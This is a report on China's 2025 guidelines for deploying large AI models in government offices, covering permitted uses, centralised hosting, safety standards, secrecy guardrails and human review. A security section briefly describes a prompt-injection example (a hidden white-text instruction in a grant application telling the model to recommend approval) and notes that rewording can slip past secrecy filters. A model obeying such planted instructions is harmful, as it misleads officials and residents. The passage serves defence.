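# China's 2025 guidelines on using large AI models in government work

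## Large models in Chinese government offices before October 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) published the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* in government work on 10 October 2025. The guidelines list suggested uses for departments at every level and give rules on who should build the systems, how to secure them and how to check their output.

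The CAC is China's internet regulator. It also works under a Communist Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The NDRC is the economic planning ministry. A large model is an AI model that is trained on very large amounts of data and can do many tasks, such as answering questions, drafting text or analysing images.

### Offices, networks and models

The levels below the central government are provinces, prefectures, counties, and finally townships and urban subdistricts. Beijing and Shanghai are cities with the rank of a province. Shenzhen is a city in Guangdong province, and Futian is a county-level district of Shenzhen. By 2025 all three governments were pursuing their own AI projects, which suggests how easily work can be duplicated. Most offices answer to the government at their own level, but some, such as tax bureaus, report to a parent department above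 them. Staff do unclassified work on the e-government external network, which the government runs separately from its classified networks.

In an office, a large model mostly answers residents' questions, drafts documents, searches files and sorts incoming requests. But a general model contains little information about a particular city's rules. Lin (2025), in *DeepSeek大模型赋能政府数字化转型*, a set of Xiamen University slides for officials on DeepSeek's models and digital government, described two remedies. One is fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples from a single field. This improves the model's answers in that field, but the examples are expensive to prepare and become outdated when policy changes. The other is a local knowledge base. Software searches the agency's own documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, and the model uses them to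 write its reply. When a rule changes, staff can replace the document without changing the model. This method reduces hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) but does not eliminate them.

### The 2023 rules and the gap they left

China already had rules for generative AI, though not for government use of it. Seven central bodies, including the CAC and the NDRC, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, sign service agreements with registered users, label generated images and video, remove illegal content and run a complaints channel. Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms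 with the authorities.

Filing (备案) is a registration, and the Measures address administrative permits separately, in Article 23. The earlier draft would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). Providers had registered 538 generative AI services with the CAC by the end of August 2025 (China Daily, 2025).

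Whether these rules bind a government office depends on who uses the tool. Article 2 applies the Measures to services for the public in mainland China, but exempts companies, research institutions, industry associations and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The list of exempt bodies ends in "etc." and does not name government agencies, so the exemption alone does not settle their position. The article's opening sentence very nearly settles it for a drafting tool that only staff can open, since such a tool is not a service to the public. A chatbot on a city's website is a public service, and the definition of a provider, "organizations and individuals", is broad enough to include the agency that runs it. It is less clear whether a chatbot that explains permit applications also has "public opinion properties", and so needs filing, because the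 Measures do not define the phrase.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, interpreted the scope in much the same way in its *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023). The report noted that government also makes internal decisions and regulates, so the Measures could not cover every use. Other laws did apply inside government offices. The Data Security Law, for instance, bars contractors that store or process government data from keeping it, using it or passing it on without authorisation. But China had no document specifically on AI in government departments, while nine other countries, including Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, issued interim guidance for their civil servants in 2023. The report recommended that China write its own guidance and that agencies start with low-risk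 work such as drafting emails and searching for information.

### From pilots to the DeepSeek rush

CAICT's report also includes an early market survey, with a table of 56 vendors of large models for government, 15 of which had registered products. CAICT compiled the table from public information and matched each vendor with the kinds of government work its product was meant for, but named no government customers. Several entries are university models, such as Peking University's ChatLaw. The introduction to the English translation, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the models as deployed by provincial and local governments, which the table is not enough to show. CAICT concluded that China remained at an initial, exploratory stage.

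Public enquiries created real demand. Beijing's 12345 line, which takes questions and complaints for the city government, received 11.04 million calls in 2020 and 75.92 million in 2022. Simple enquiries made up 88% of the 2022 total. Of the 56 vendors, 29 were targeting public services of this sort, more than targeted any other use.

One of CAICT's four case studies covers "Heart of Guangdong", a provincial service platform. China Telecom fine-tuned a model on the platform's knowledge base and on provincial and city policy documents. The model answers residents' questions online, suggests answers and helps with forms for hotline staff, and analyzes public complaints for officials. CAICT reported that its answers were more than 90% accurate but did not give a test method or sample size. In Heilongjiang, a northeastern province, China Mobile's model had handled 107,100 question-and-answer sessions,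 with a reported satisfaction rate of 98.7%. Satisfaction is a weak guide to accuracy because residents who ask about a rule often can't recognize a wrong answer.

Cost held back wider use. According to Lin, a government model used to need a budget of about ten million yuan and half a year of adjustment. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, lowered the cost when it released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download and run both models, so an agency needed only the hardware. Suppliers began to sell "all-in-one machines", servers with a DeepSeek model already installed, and Lin's slides list about 30 such products. A machine with eight AI chips could serve a team of 30 people. For the full-size model, Lin estimated an entry-level price of 1.5 to 2.5 million yuan, rising to ten million or more for a cluster of servers.

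Orders for these machines rose by 300% after the Spring Festival of 2025, according to Lin, and the buyers now included township governments. He gave no source or base figure for the increase, so it is better evidence of direction than of size. The places he named by 9 March, the date of the slides, are more informative:

- Khorgos, on the border with Kazakhstan, had a service assistant that could converse in Russian, Kazakh and Uyghur.
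- Wu'an, in Hebei province, had put DeepSeek into its service app, where it could produce a guide to applying for a hazardous-chemicals licence within 30 seconds.
- Beijing's market regulator was using it to answer questions about company registration around the clock.
- Meizhou, in Guangdong, had cut waiting times on its hotline by 28% and was sending more than 90% of requests directly to the right office.

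Futian drew the most attention, with its "digital employees". These could draft official documents in seconds rather than days, with more than 95% accuracy in format, and cut review time by 90%. A correctly formatted document can still contain factual errors, and the district seems to have recognised this risk. It issued interim rules that assign every digital employee a human "AI guardian" and require a person to review all of its decisions.

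### Shenzhen's lists and grants

Shenzhen instead published what its departments wanted and invited companies to build it. The Shenzhen government's *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, the fourth batch of its "City+AI" uses, describes 50 applications for government, each with a named contact. The list is undated, but one entry cites figures up to October 2024, so it cannot be earlier than that.

The first entry is an assistant to guide residents through government services. The city's targets for developers were that more than 90% of its answers should be accurate and more than 90% of users should rate it well. The health insurance bureau wanted to halve the 18,000 enquiries a month that it received through the hotline. The traffic police hoped to need a third fewer officers to handle incident reports. The justice bureau wanted a tool to draft administrative penalty decisions. It would accept 70% accuracy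 in the first phase, when the tool would draw on a knowledge base of 150,000 cases, and at least 90% later. The lower initial target is hard to defend unless an official checks every draft, because a penalty decision matters much more to the person who receives it than a misdirected enquiry does.

The Shenzhen government's guide to its 2025 grants for government AI applications, *2025年深圳市政务人工智能开放场景应用专项资金申请指南* (2025), offered developers up to 5 million, 3 million or 1 million yuan, depending on their score. The product had to meet a need that the city had published between 30 October 2024 and 30 October 2025, and it had to be in use. Applicants needed outside reports on performance and security, plus a stamped report from the department that used the product. Applications opened on 1 November 2025, after the national guidelines had come out, but the scheme rests on a 2024 city policy and operating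 rules issued in 2025. Requiring the product to be in use is a sensible guard against funding showpieces, although the department that asked for the product also writes the report on its usefulness.

A second city document, the Shenzhen government's *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*, lists another 50 government uses, from meeting minutes to forms for emergency police calls. It is also undated and may well date from after October 2025.

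### Waste, leaks and false answers

By the spring of 2025, analysts were describing problems caused by the rush. Lin's slides reproduce a critique by the Renmin Zhongke research institute, which found that some local governments had bought DeepSeek systems and computing equipment without assessing their needs, resulting in duplicate systems and underused equipment. In one approval process, AI shortened several steps, but the office had to add staff to check its work, and total costs rose. The institute also warned that plausible but false answers about policy could mislead residents and damage trust in government, and that offices that relied too heavily on the system would struggle when it failed.

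Lin rated the risk of hallucination, or false answers, as higher for reasoning models than for general ones. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering, and R1, the model that set off the rush, is one of them.

An official who sends an internal document to a model on a company's servers risks leaking it, because the agency no longer controls the text. The institute therefore advised agencies never to send non-public data to a model through an outside interface, and to prefer domestic computing equipment. The obvious way for a small office to follow that advice was to buy its own machine, which creates duplicate systems. A shared model on the government's own network would reduce both leaks and duplication, but a county cannot readily set one up alone.

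### The campaign against digital formalism

An older campaign against "formalism" already covered projects built for show. Chinese officials use the term for work that keeps up appearances but achieves little, such as needless meetings and reports. "Digital formalism" refers to software projects that add work or serve display without bringing real benefit. The October 2025 guidelines cite two sets of rules against it.

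The earlier set is the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's *关于防治“指尖上的形式主义”的若干意见* (2023), its opinions on "formalism at the fingertips", published on 18 December 2023. They cover government apps, public accounts on online platforms and the chat groups officials use for work. *Crackdown intensifies on 'formalism at fingertips'* (Cao, 2023) reported that the commission believed apps and accounts had multiplied without proper management. The commission gave departments one to two years to set up procedures for reviewing and registering these tools, collecting feedback on them and closing the useless ones, and three to five years to make supervision routine. The scope does not name large models, but an AI assistant inside a government app would fall within it.

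The later set is broader and carries more authority. In August 2024 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued 21 rules on reducing burdens at the lowest levels of government. Xinhua's *China's new rules target red tape to unburden grassroots officials* (2024) called them the first intra-Party regulations on the subject. They limit meetings and documents and clarify local governments' responsibilities. On 6 August 2025, Xinhua (2025) published the two offices' notice on the rules, which told Party discipline bodies to enforce them strictly.

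Zhang (2025), writing in China Daily, reported nearly 92,000 formalism cases between January and November 2024, with about 135,000 officials penalized, up from 46,000 cases and 70,000 officials the year before. These figures cover formalism of every kind and don't separate out cases involving software or AI. Still, an official who bought a DeepSeek machine in 2025 and left it idle was taking a career risk as well as wasting money.

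### The "AI+" opinions of August 2025

Pressure from the central government to adopt AI still grew. On 26 August 2025 the government released the State Council's opinions on *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a directive to all provinces and ministries. It covers six fields for AI, ranging from science to global cooperation and including governance. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027. It set no numerical target for public governance, saying only that the role of AI should be "significantly enhanced" by the same year.

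The directive is brief on government work itself. It tells departments to advance AI "in a safe, steady, and orderly fashion" and to move towards services that identify what people need, plan ahead for it and use AI throughout the paperwork. Neighbouring passages extend AI to public tendering, city infrastructure, disaster prevention and policing. Provincial officials reading the directive in September 2025 knew that they should use more AI, and that the formalism rules allowed them to be punished for using it badly. The passage on government affairs did not help them decide whether to build their own model or share one, or how far staff should check the answers.

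## October 2025: which uses the guidelines name and who may build the models

The CAC and the NDRC issued the guidelines, though Trivium China's *State Council releases AI+Government Services* (2025) mistakenly credits the State Council. The CAC published them on its website on 10 October 2025, but its notice gives no date of issue, only that the two bodies had "recently" issued the text together (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted guidelines for deployment and application of large-scale AI models* (2025) gives 10 October as the adoption date. The central government's English-language site ran a summary, which the People's Government of Hunan Province reposted on 12 October 2025 as *China Releases Guidelines to Direct the Implementation of AI in Government Work*. A full English translation from Georgetown University's Center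 for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is dated 30 July 2026.

### How binding the text is

The two agencies call the guidelines a "work orientation and basic reference" for government departments and promise to adjust them as experience grows. The guidelines set no penalties or deadlines and do not name a body to inspect departments for compliance.

*China TMT* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, listed the guidelines under industry guidance, separate from legislation. The Beijing Lawyers Association (2025) called them guiding opinions in its compliance guide for government AI contracts, *政务领域人工智能技术合作合规指南*, but also advised readers on how to meet their "requirements".

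A department therefore does not break the law just by ignoring the guidelines, but it may break one of the rules they repeat, such as the 2023 Interim Measures, secrecy discipline or the provisions against formalism.

The wording also varies in strength from clause to clause. In CSET's translation, the main deployment clauses run as follows:

| Who | What | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| All departments | Choose from the listed uses | "may" |
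| All departments | Deploy models in a coordinated, centralised way | "shall" |
| All departments | Build a system in one place and reuse it in many | "shall explore" |
| Departments with general needs | Adopt filed, market-tested models | "should" |
| Departments with specialised needs | Train vertical models | "may" |
| Provinces | Set up a unified service platform | "shall" |
| Prefectures | Follow their province's requirements | "shall" |
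| Counties and below | Reuse higher-level models and not build their own | "should, in principle" |

The difference between "shall" and "should" may come from the translation. CAICT's (2025) report on digital government, *数字政府建设发展研究报告*, quotes the Chinese sentence on centralised deployment, which uses the verb 应 (yīng). This can be translated as either word. CSET uses "shall", while a machine translation that circulated with the CAC's notice uses "should". The distinctions between 应 and weaker terms such as "may", "explore" (探索) and "in principle" are safer to rely on.

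The two translations also differ in substance. In CSET's translation, departments adopt "only" filed models for general uses, while the machine translation doesn't include the word "only". CSET's translation has counties "not" building their own models, while the machine translation has them "no longer" doing so, which sounds more like a stop to new projects. Neither version requires a county to scrap a server it already owns.

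Some official and press summaries misstate how strict the guidelines are. Lin Yuchen (2025) wrote in *New Stage in China's Digital Governance Transformation*, a Science and Technology Daily article, that provinces are "encouraged" to set up platforms, which is weaker than the guidelines' wording. The government's English summary dropped "in principle" from the rule for counties, which made the rule sound stricter than it is.

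### The 13 uses

Departments may try the listed uses that suit local conditions, but they don't have to adopt any. Only the entry on drafting documents mentions large language models by name. Other entries call for computer vision, anomaly detection or reinforcement learning, so a department could implement much of the list with older kinds of software.

Three of the uses are services to the public: answering questions, helping with paperwork, and matching people and companies to policies that benefit them. For the matching, staff first break each policy into its conditions, descriptive labels, triggers for a notice, and steps for application and payment. Software compares those entries with government data on residents and firms, notifies the likely matches, and guides them through the application in one place. The owner of a small factory might learn of a subsidy this way, but if the records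 about her factory are out of date, she gets no notice and can't tell that the system missed her.

The social governance uses are inspection patrols, help for law enforcement and prediction of market risks. In an inspection patrol, drones, cameras and sensors send images and readings from roads, bridges, gas pipes, drains and heating networks. The software checks these for anything abnormal, such as a cracked surface or a drop in pressure, then alerts staff and recommends a response based on how serious the fault seems. This allows more frequent checks than crews could make on foot.

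Office work covers drafting, searching for documents and assigning tasks. If a resident calls the 12345 hotline about a blocked drain, for example, the system identifies the subject of the call, fills in part of the work order, ranks its urgency and proposes an office to handle it. According to *青浦区政务智能应用建设项目需求* (Qingpu district, 2026), the specification for an AI project in this county-level part of Shanghai, such a system was appealing because staff relied on their individual experience to sort and handle hotline orders, which made it hard to keep common standards.

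The four uses in decision support are disaster warnings, emergency response, policy assessment and the review of project documents. After a chemical leak, an emergency system would estimate how severe the leak was, how far it might spread and how the public was reacting. It would then simulate the available response plans, given the scenario and the location of crews and equipment, and recommend where to send them. The guidelines suggest reinforcement learning for this, a method where software tries many actions and learns to prefer those that score well. Serious emergencies are rare, so officials have few real cases to check such advice against.

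### Do the guidelines promote surveillance?

In the introduction to its translation, CSET writes that the guidelines encourage faster paperwork, prediction of events such as natural disasters, and more effective surveillance. It does not tie the point about surveillance to a particular clause. CSET made a stronger claim in its earlier introduction to CAICT's 2023 report on large models in government. It argued that many local governments' focus on detecting and suppressing social disturbances early suggests that they use such models to intensify state surveillance.

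The entry on inspection patrols covers the use of drones and video surveillance with real-time analysis, and lists "anomalous behavior" among the things to detect. Alibaba Cloud's *数字政府2.0* (2026) reproduces the entry's Chinese heading in a set of slides as 智能监测巡检, "intelligent monitoring and inspection". The objects of monitoring are buildings, roads, bridges and utility networks, and the stated aim is to find faults and hazards sooner. The guidelines do not define "anomalous behavior". In this setting it would include someone digging above a gas main, and it might include a crowd on a bridge.

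Other entries support CSET's reading better. Law enforcement staff would use speech recognition and video analysis to find leads and generate case reports. Emergency systems would analyse public reactions to "public safety emergencies and other sudden incidents", which could cover a street protest as well as a chemical leak. Both uses involve analysing what people do and say, though the stated purposes are faster, more consistent enforcement and better use of rescue resources.

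One project in the Shenzhen government's undated list of government uses combines a public service with monitoring. It would give about 500,000 parties to labour disputes and their representatives legal advice at any hour, along with written arbitration recommendations. It would also give the authorities tools to monitor risky cases and keep control of important ones. It is unclear from the published description whether a worker's question about unpaid wages would be used for that monitoring.

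CSET's summary is therefore defensible as a forecast of what some offices will do with the guidelines, but less accurate as an account of the guidelines' stated aims. None of the 13 entries mentions facial recognition, tracking named individuals or watching political activity. But the guidelines do not specifically ban reusing inspection footage for these purposes. They only give a general instruction to protect personal information.

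### Choosing a model

A department should first work out what it needs, how the system would function and how to deploy it. The next step depends on the type of use.

For general uses with plenty of data, such as answering questions or drafting documents, a government department should choose a product that is proven on the market and that its provider has filed with the cyberspace authorities. The national cybersecurity standards committee had already called for filed models and centralised construction in its specification of 11 September 2025, according to Bird & Bird's summary. The Beijing Lawyers Association turned the advice into a contract term by including a blank in its template for the base model's name and filing number. Filing is thus close to a requirement for selling to government, and Digital Policy Alert classes the guidelines under access to public procurement.

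A department may, however, train a vertical model for specialised work with complicated rules, such as law enforcement or market-risk prediction. A vertical model is one trained further on the data and expert knowledge of a single field. Beijing's justice bureau has built one for administrative reconsideration, the procedure for asking the authorities to review an official decision. The lawyers' association, which drew on that project for its guide, called it the first of its kind in the country. National ministries are also to explore vertical models for their own fields and coordinate them with the provinces, which would spare each province from training its own.

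Filing and a record on the market are both criteria for choosing a model, so CSET's introduction goes slightly too far in stating that the guidelines do not specify how governments should choose. The guidelines recommend no particular model or company. They also leave "market-tested" undefined, so a purchasing officer has to decide whether, for example, a product with three customers qualifies.

Under the guidelines, departments should use computing power and models available over the internet if they can keep secrets and sensitive information from leaking. The guidelines also encourage experiments with AI agents and embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines).

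### Who hosts the models

The CAC and the NDRC want as few separate systems as possible. They point departments to two national schemes for computing power. One, "East-West Compute Transfer", places data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheaper, to serve the crowded east.

Each province must set up a unified service platform for large models and connect it to its existing systems for managing government cloud services and software. Provinces may also run the models and the computing power centrally and offer them to lower-level governments over the e-government external network. Central departments may do the same for their subordinate units. The two English versions differ on whether the central departments or the provinces must first have "the necessary preconditions". This matters to a poor province, which has to provide a platform either way but might not have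 to host the models itself.

The platform also keeps what the guidelines call a "unified ledger", a single register of the computing power, models and datasets on the province's external network. An office can look up what exists and apply to use it, and the platform allocates capacity and monitors how the models run. Shanghai has begun such a platform at city level, which the municipal government describes in a tender as managing mainstream models and computing power.

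Prefectures deploy models under their province's requirements. Counties, townships and subdistricts should in principle use the models and computing power of the government above them. Tax bureaus and other offices that answer to a parent department are to coordinate their models, data and computing power within their own hierarchy.

The guidelines justify this arrangement by saying that shared systems save money and prevent "model silos", separate models that offices elsewhere cannot reuse. They add that central management makes security more uniform than leaving each office to protect its own small systems. CAICT also cites tight budgets and local governments' record of building overlapping systems and then neglecting to maintain them. It thinks the lowest levels of government should in principle stop building large platforms and use those of higher levels.

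Poorer regions already rely heavily on systems that the province builds for everyone, and CAICT found that local governments there have little room to change them. Some of these systems fit local needs badly, which makes the service to residents worse. CAICT recommends letting cities and counties adjust functions and procedures on top of the shared system. It was writing about digital government in general and did not say how common the problem is, but large models seem likely to have the same problem, since a provincial team cannot know every county's procedures.

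### Paying by use

The guidelines propose that departments explore a different way of buying, in which companies compete to build and operate the systems and government pays for the service according to use.

Payment by use would change the incentives behind the DeepSeek rush. The seller of an all-in-one machine earns the same however much staff use it. If the government paid by use, an idle system would cost it little, and the supplier would have a reason to make the system useful. But suppliers would also earn more from unnecessary use, such as when a chatbot takes five exchanges to answer a simple question. The guidelines do not suggest a price or a unit of use, so each buyer will have to negotiate both.

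### A county office that wants an assistant

Consider a county service office that wants an online assistant to answer residents' questions about permits, benefits and opening hours.

Question answering is one of the general uses, so the model should be a filed product with a record on the market. The county should not normally choose and install the model itself. It should first ask the prefecture or province which models the shared platform offers, then apply for access and computing capacity.

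The model would run on the e-government external network, while residents would ask questions through a public website or app. The guidelines do not describe the link needed between the two, so the province's technical requirements would have to cover it. The county might prefer to rent a model over the internet. The general rule on internet resources leaves that possible for non-sensitive work, but the rule for counties points to whatever the higher government already uses.

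The county can contribute its own knowledge base, including lists of documents, fees, office addresses and answers to common questions. For this use, the guidelines recommend retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from such a knowledge base. Chen and Yu (2025), in *从人工窗口到智能问答*, an article from the University of Hong Kong's business school, reported that this method handled government enquiries accurately, including more complex ones, and took far less time, computing power and money than further training of the model. Much of what adapts this kind of assistant to local needs can therefore come from the documents, which eases CAICT's worry about shared systems. But a border county like Khorgos needs several languages, and local documents will not help if the shared model handles those languages poorly.

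The county should not train its own large model, or buy a server with DeepSeek installed and run the assistant from that, because the rule covers deploying models as well as building them. A county that did either would have to rely on the words "in principle", and the guidelines list no exceptions and name no office that could grant one. They also don't cover what a county should do if its province has no platform yet. The provinces have no deadline, so the wait could be long.

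## October 2025: the rules on security, data and human checking

A county office that connects to its province's model still has to keep the assistant secure, keep secrets out of it and make sure its answers are right. The later parts of the CAC and NDRC guidelines cover these duties, but no clause sets a pass mark, so departments have to look for one in other documents.

### Testing and defending the system

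Before launch, a department should test the application's algorithms, generated content, functions, configuration and connected data, and check it for vulnerabilities. Testing the answers alone is not enough, because an assistant may answer every sample question correctly while a configuration error lets any visitor open the staff version. The guidelines don't say who should run the tests, so a department could leave them to the supplier of the product being tested.

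After launch, the department should monitor the system's availability, response speed, accuracy and security. Software can time the responses, but someone who knows the rules has to mark a sample of answers to measure accuracy.

The guidelines name two kinds of attack to detect and block. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a company might add a line in white type to its grant application, telling the model to recommend approval. A filter can search for such instructions, but attackers can reword them, so limiting what the model can do is also wise. In a resource exhaustion attack, someone floods the system with long or repeated requests until it slows down for everyone else. Capping the number and length of each user's requests helps.

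Departments should also keep logs, audit them regularly and prepare emergency plans. If a resident complains, the log can show her question and the model's answer. The guidelines refer only to existing regulations for reporting incidents. In its compliance guide of 26 October 2025, the Beijing Lawyers Association says agencies and suppliers should report a risk within 24 hours if it endangers national security or the public interest.

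### What the national safety standard measures

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025, three weeks after the CAC published the guidelines. This recommended national standard supports the filing of models and sets pass marks, which the guidelines do not.

| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
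|---|---|---|
| Answers, marked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks |
| Answers, marked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the same risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

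Eight of the 31 risks concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. Another twelve cover commercial violations and harm to other people's rights, including their privacy. Only the last two, grossly inaccurate content and unhelpful content, concern quality. The standard applies both mainly to services with higher safety needs, such as medical or financial information.

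Developers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, but only 20 need to cover accuracy and 20 usefulness. An answer counts as inaccurate only if it grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge or mainstream views, so the test would not catch a wrong income limit for a housing subsidy. For everyday accuracy, assessors check whether the developer's technical plans include measures to improve it. Passing is therefore decent evidence that a model avoids banned content, but very weak evidence that it knows the rules for a benefit.

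Like the 2023 Interim Measures, the standard covers services to the public, mainly those that can shape public opinion. Of the 13 government uses, it best fits question answering and help with paperwork. It does not cover drafting tools for staff, but the model inside such a tool should be a filed one, so it will usually have gone through the assessment.

A city that builds a chatbot on a filed model may not need to file again. The Guangzhou government's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes a separate procedure, registration (登记), for public services that can shape opinion and that call a model someone else has already filed. This saves work, but the original assessment did not cover the city's own documents, so the department's tests before launch have to cover them.

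### Records of the data

Departments should grade their data by type and sensitivity. For example, a published permit guide could go into a public assistant's knowledge base, while an internal procedure could go only into a staff tool. Departments should also keep a ledger of the source, type and amount of data used for training, fine-tuning and knowledge bases. Staff can use the ledger to trace a wrong answer to the document behind it. The guidelines separately call for timely updates, so a careful office would also record when each document expires.

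Data and base models must come from lawful sources, as the 2023 Interim Measures already required. The standard adds that a developer may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". More unusually, the guidelines tell departments to use the news media's experience in content review to vet training data. Editors in China's state media know the approved wording of policy, so this check is probably as much political as factual.

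The State Administration for Market Regulation is more specific about personal information than the guidelines are. Developers must get consent before training on personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. Users must also have an easy way to stop a service from training on what they type, such as a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen.

The Beijing lawyers advise agencies to verify the real identity of members of the public who use a model. Together with the logs, this would give an agency a record of what each resident asked. The lawyers' clause forbids suppliers to keep or pass on such records unlawfully, but it sets no limit on the agency. People with embarrassing questions about debt or illness might reasonably prefer to phone instead of using the model.

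### Keeping secrets out of the model

The guidelines repeat an old rule of secrecy discipline, "classified information shall not be put online", and extend the protection to work secrets and other sensitive information. Work secrets are internal government information that is not a state secret but may not be disclosed. Staff must not enter any of these kinds of information into an unclassified model. Departments may still introduce AI on classified networks "steadily", under the requirements of the national secrecy authority.

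Departments are to install "guardrails" to enforce this. The guidelines don't describe the technology, but a typical guardrail scans each message or file before it reaches the model. It looks for secrecy markings, listed keywords and patterns such as identity numbers, and blocks the message or file if it finds any. An official who rewords a secret paragraph and leaves out the marking may get past it.

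Hong Weida, an academic at Heilongjiang's Communist Party school, writes that the province uses guardrails at the input, in the model's reasoning and in the audit of permissions (*人工智能+政务服务*, Heilongjiang Daily, 2026).

Permissions matter because harmless files can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose an office's files include a police duty roster, an order for extra cars and a notice closing a road on Thursday. None is secret, but a model that can search all three could work out that a senior leader is about to visit. A filter that checks one message at a time would find nothing wrong. It is safer to let the model search only files the user may already read, but this also fails if the user may read all three.

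The secrecy rules apply until the department retires the model. The Beijing lawyers recommend that the supplier either return the project's data at delivery and destroy every copy, or anonymise the data in a way the agency accepts.

### The supportive role and the checks on output

The guidelines give large models a "supportive" (辅助型) role, meaning they assist staff. Futian district applies a strict version of this. Output from its "digital employees" takes effect only after the human guardian confirms it, according to *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況*, a 2025 fact sheet on AI in Shenzhen's government by Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat. Judges at Shenzhen's intermediate court similarly have to review, amend and decide at each stage when they use the court's system, which had helped to draft 160,000 judicial documents by March 2025.

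The national text is looser. Departments must display a prominent warning about the model's limitations, label its output and decide which questions it should refuse. For services to the public, they must also strictly enforce content review and keep answers within the department's area of work, so a tax assistant, for instance, should not give medical advice.

The guidelines list three ways to check the content: manual review, real-time risk control and cross-verification between models. Departments are to adopt measures "reasonably", in view of the use and their technical capabilities. Each method has a different weakness:

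- A person who knows the rules can catch a subtle mistake, but is slow and may start approving everything.
- A real-time filter can check every answer for banned words or topics, but a false answer in polite official language will usually pass.
- A second model can flag an answer it disagrees with, but two models that read the same outdated document will probably agree.

Human review is easiest to arrange for internal work, where an official has to read a draft before sending it. It is hardest for a public chatbot, which, under the guidelines, should reply in real time. Residents have the most contact with the model through such chatbots, but no staff member sees an answer before they do, so calling the model's role "supportive" means least there.

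### Are humans responsible for the outputs?

The guidelines require departments to set up a system of responsibility for safety and security, and to assign duties to those who process data, train models and run applications. Departments must also sign agreements with users that specify each side's rights and responsibilities. The guidelines do not specify who is responsible for a wrong output, and they allow a department to choose an automatic check instead of a human one. The common summary that humans are responsible for what the models produce is therefore a fair reading of the guidelines' spirit, but it goes beyond the text.

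Two months later, in *政务智能体发展研究报告*, its report on AI agents in government, CAICT (2025) called for legislation to fill gaps in the rules on who is responsible. It also called for a principle of final human responsibility, under which agents are only auxiliary tools in administrative decisions. These proposals suggest that the guidelines had not settled the question of responsibility.

CAICT also proposed that "whoever uses it is responsible" (谁使用、谁负责). This rule works for an official who signs a penalty notice that a model drafted, but works badly for a public chatbot because the user is arguably the resident. CAICT was also concerned that officials would sign without reading, and wanted their appraisals to cover the quality of their checks as well as the time they saved.

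Hong proposes that people keep the power of review and the final decision whenever an automated decision affects the major rights of citizens or organisations. Agencies would register models used for administrative decisions before launch, and outside auditors would test them for fairness and accuracy. If a system behaved abnormally, it would shut off automatically and staff would take over. China's Personal Information Protection Law already lets people refuse a decision made solely by an automated system if it significantly affects them. Hong's version is stronger because the agency would have to involve a person even if nobody objected. But it is a proposal in a newspaper, and he does not define "major".

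### How the Beijing lawyers divide the work

The lawyers' guide is the more practical document for an agency about to sign a contract. It is only advisory, but it assigns most tasks to a named side:

| Task | Agency | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Provides experts and describes the use | Designs and tests it, and takes measures to make output accurate |
| Data | Approves what the supplier may do and supervises it | Protects the data and does not use it without consent |
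| Users | Explains the limits, verifies identity, signs the service agreement | Keeps the service running |
| Daily operation | Manages accounts and permissions | Keeps logs and backups, and employs people to monitor content |
| Labels on public content | Provides the service agreement | Adds visible and hidden labels |
| Security flaws | Fixes, informs users and reports, jointly with the supplier | Same duties, jointly with the agency |

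Under the template contract, the product goes through an expert review, a preliminary acceptance, a trial run and a final acceptance. At each review, the agency can send the work back for free improvements. But if the agency holds no review, or raises no objection within a reasonable time, the work counts as accepted, so an agency could accept an assistant that nobody had tested.

The template also requires the supplier to pay if its work infringes a third party's intellectual property, but it has no similar clause for a resident who loses money because of a wrong answer. The agency and the supplier can write accuracy targets into the acceptance criteria, which would let the agency hold the supplier to them, but the targets would not determine what either party owes the resident.

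### One wrong answer about a benefit

Shenzhen's list of government AI uses includes a question-answering tool for social insurance and retirement. Suppose a woman asks such a tool whether she qualifies for an allowance. The city widened the eligibility rules last month, but the tool's knowledge base still contains the old ones. The tool answers that she does not qualify, so she doesn't apply before the deadline.

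The data rules offer the best chance of preventing this. If the office had recorded the date of each document and made someone responsible for replacing outdated ones, the old rule would have been removed before she asked. The lawyers' guide does not specify whether the agency or the supplier is responsible for this, so the contract should specify it.

Tests before launch would have missed the error because the answer was correct at the time. The standard calls for a new assessment after important updates to a model, but not after a change in policy. The real-time filter would let the answer through because the answer is polite, lawful and on topic. A second model would help only if it consulted an up-to-date source, such as the department's website. Staff might well have spotted the mistake, but only if the office referred questions about eligibility to them before replying.

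The warning on the screen would at least tell the woman that her answer could be wrong. Chen and Yu argue that users also need to see what an answer is based on. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a prototype, described in *大语言模型驱动的可信政务问答技术*, that can show the retrieved material on which it based its reply. If the woman saw that her answer rested on a rule from 2023, she might call the office to check.

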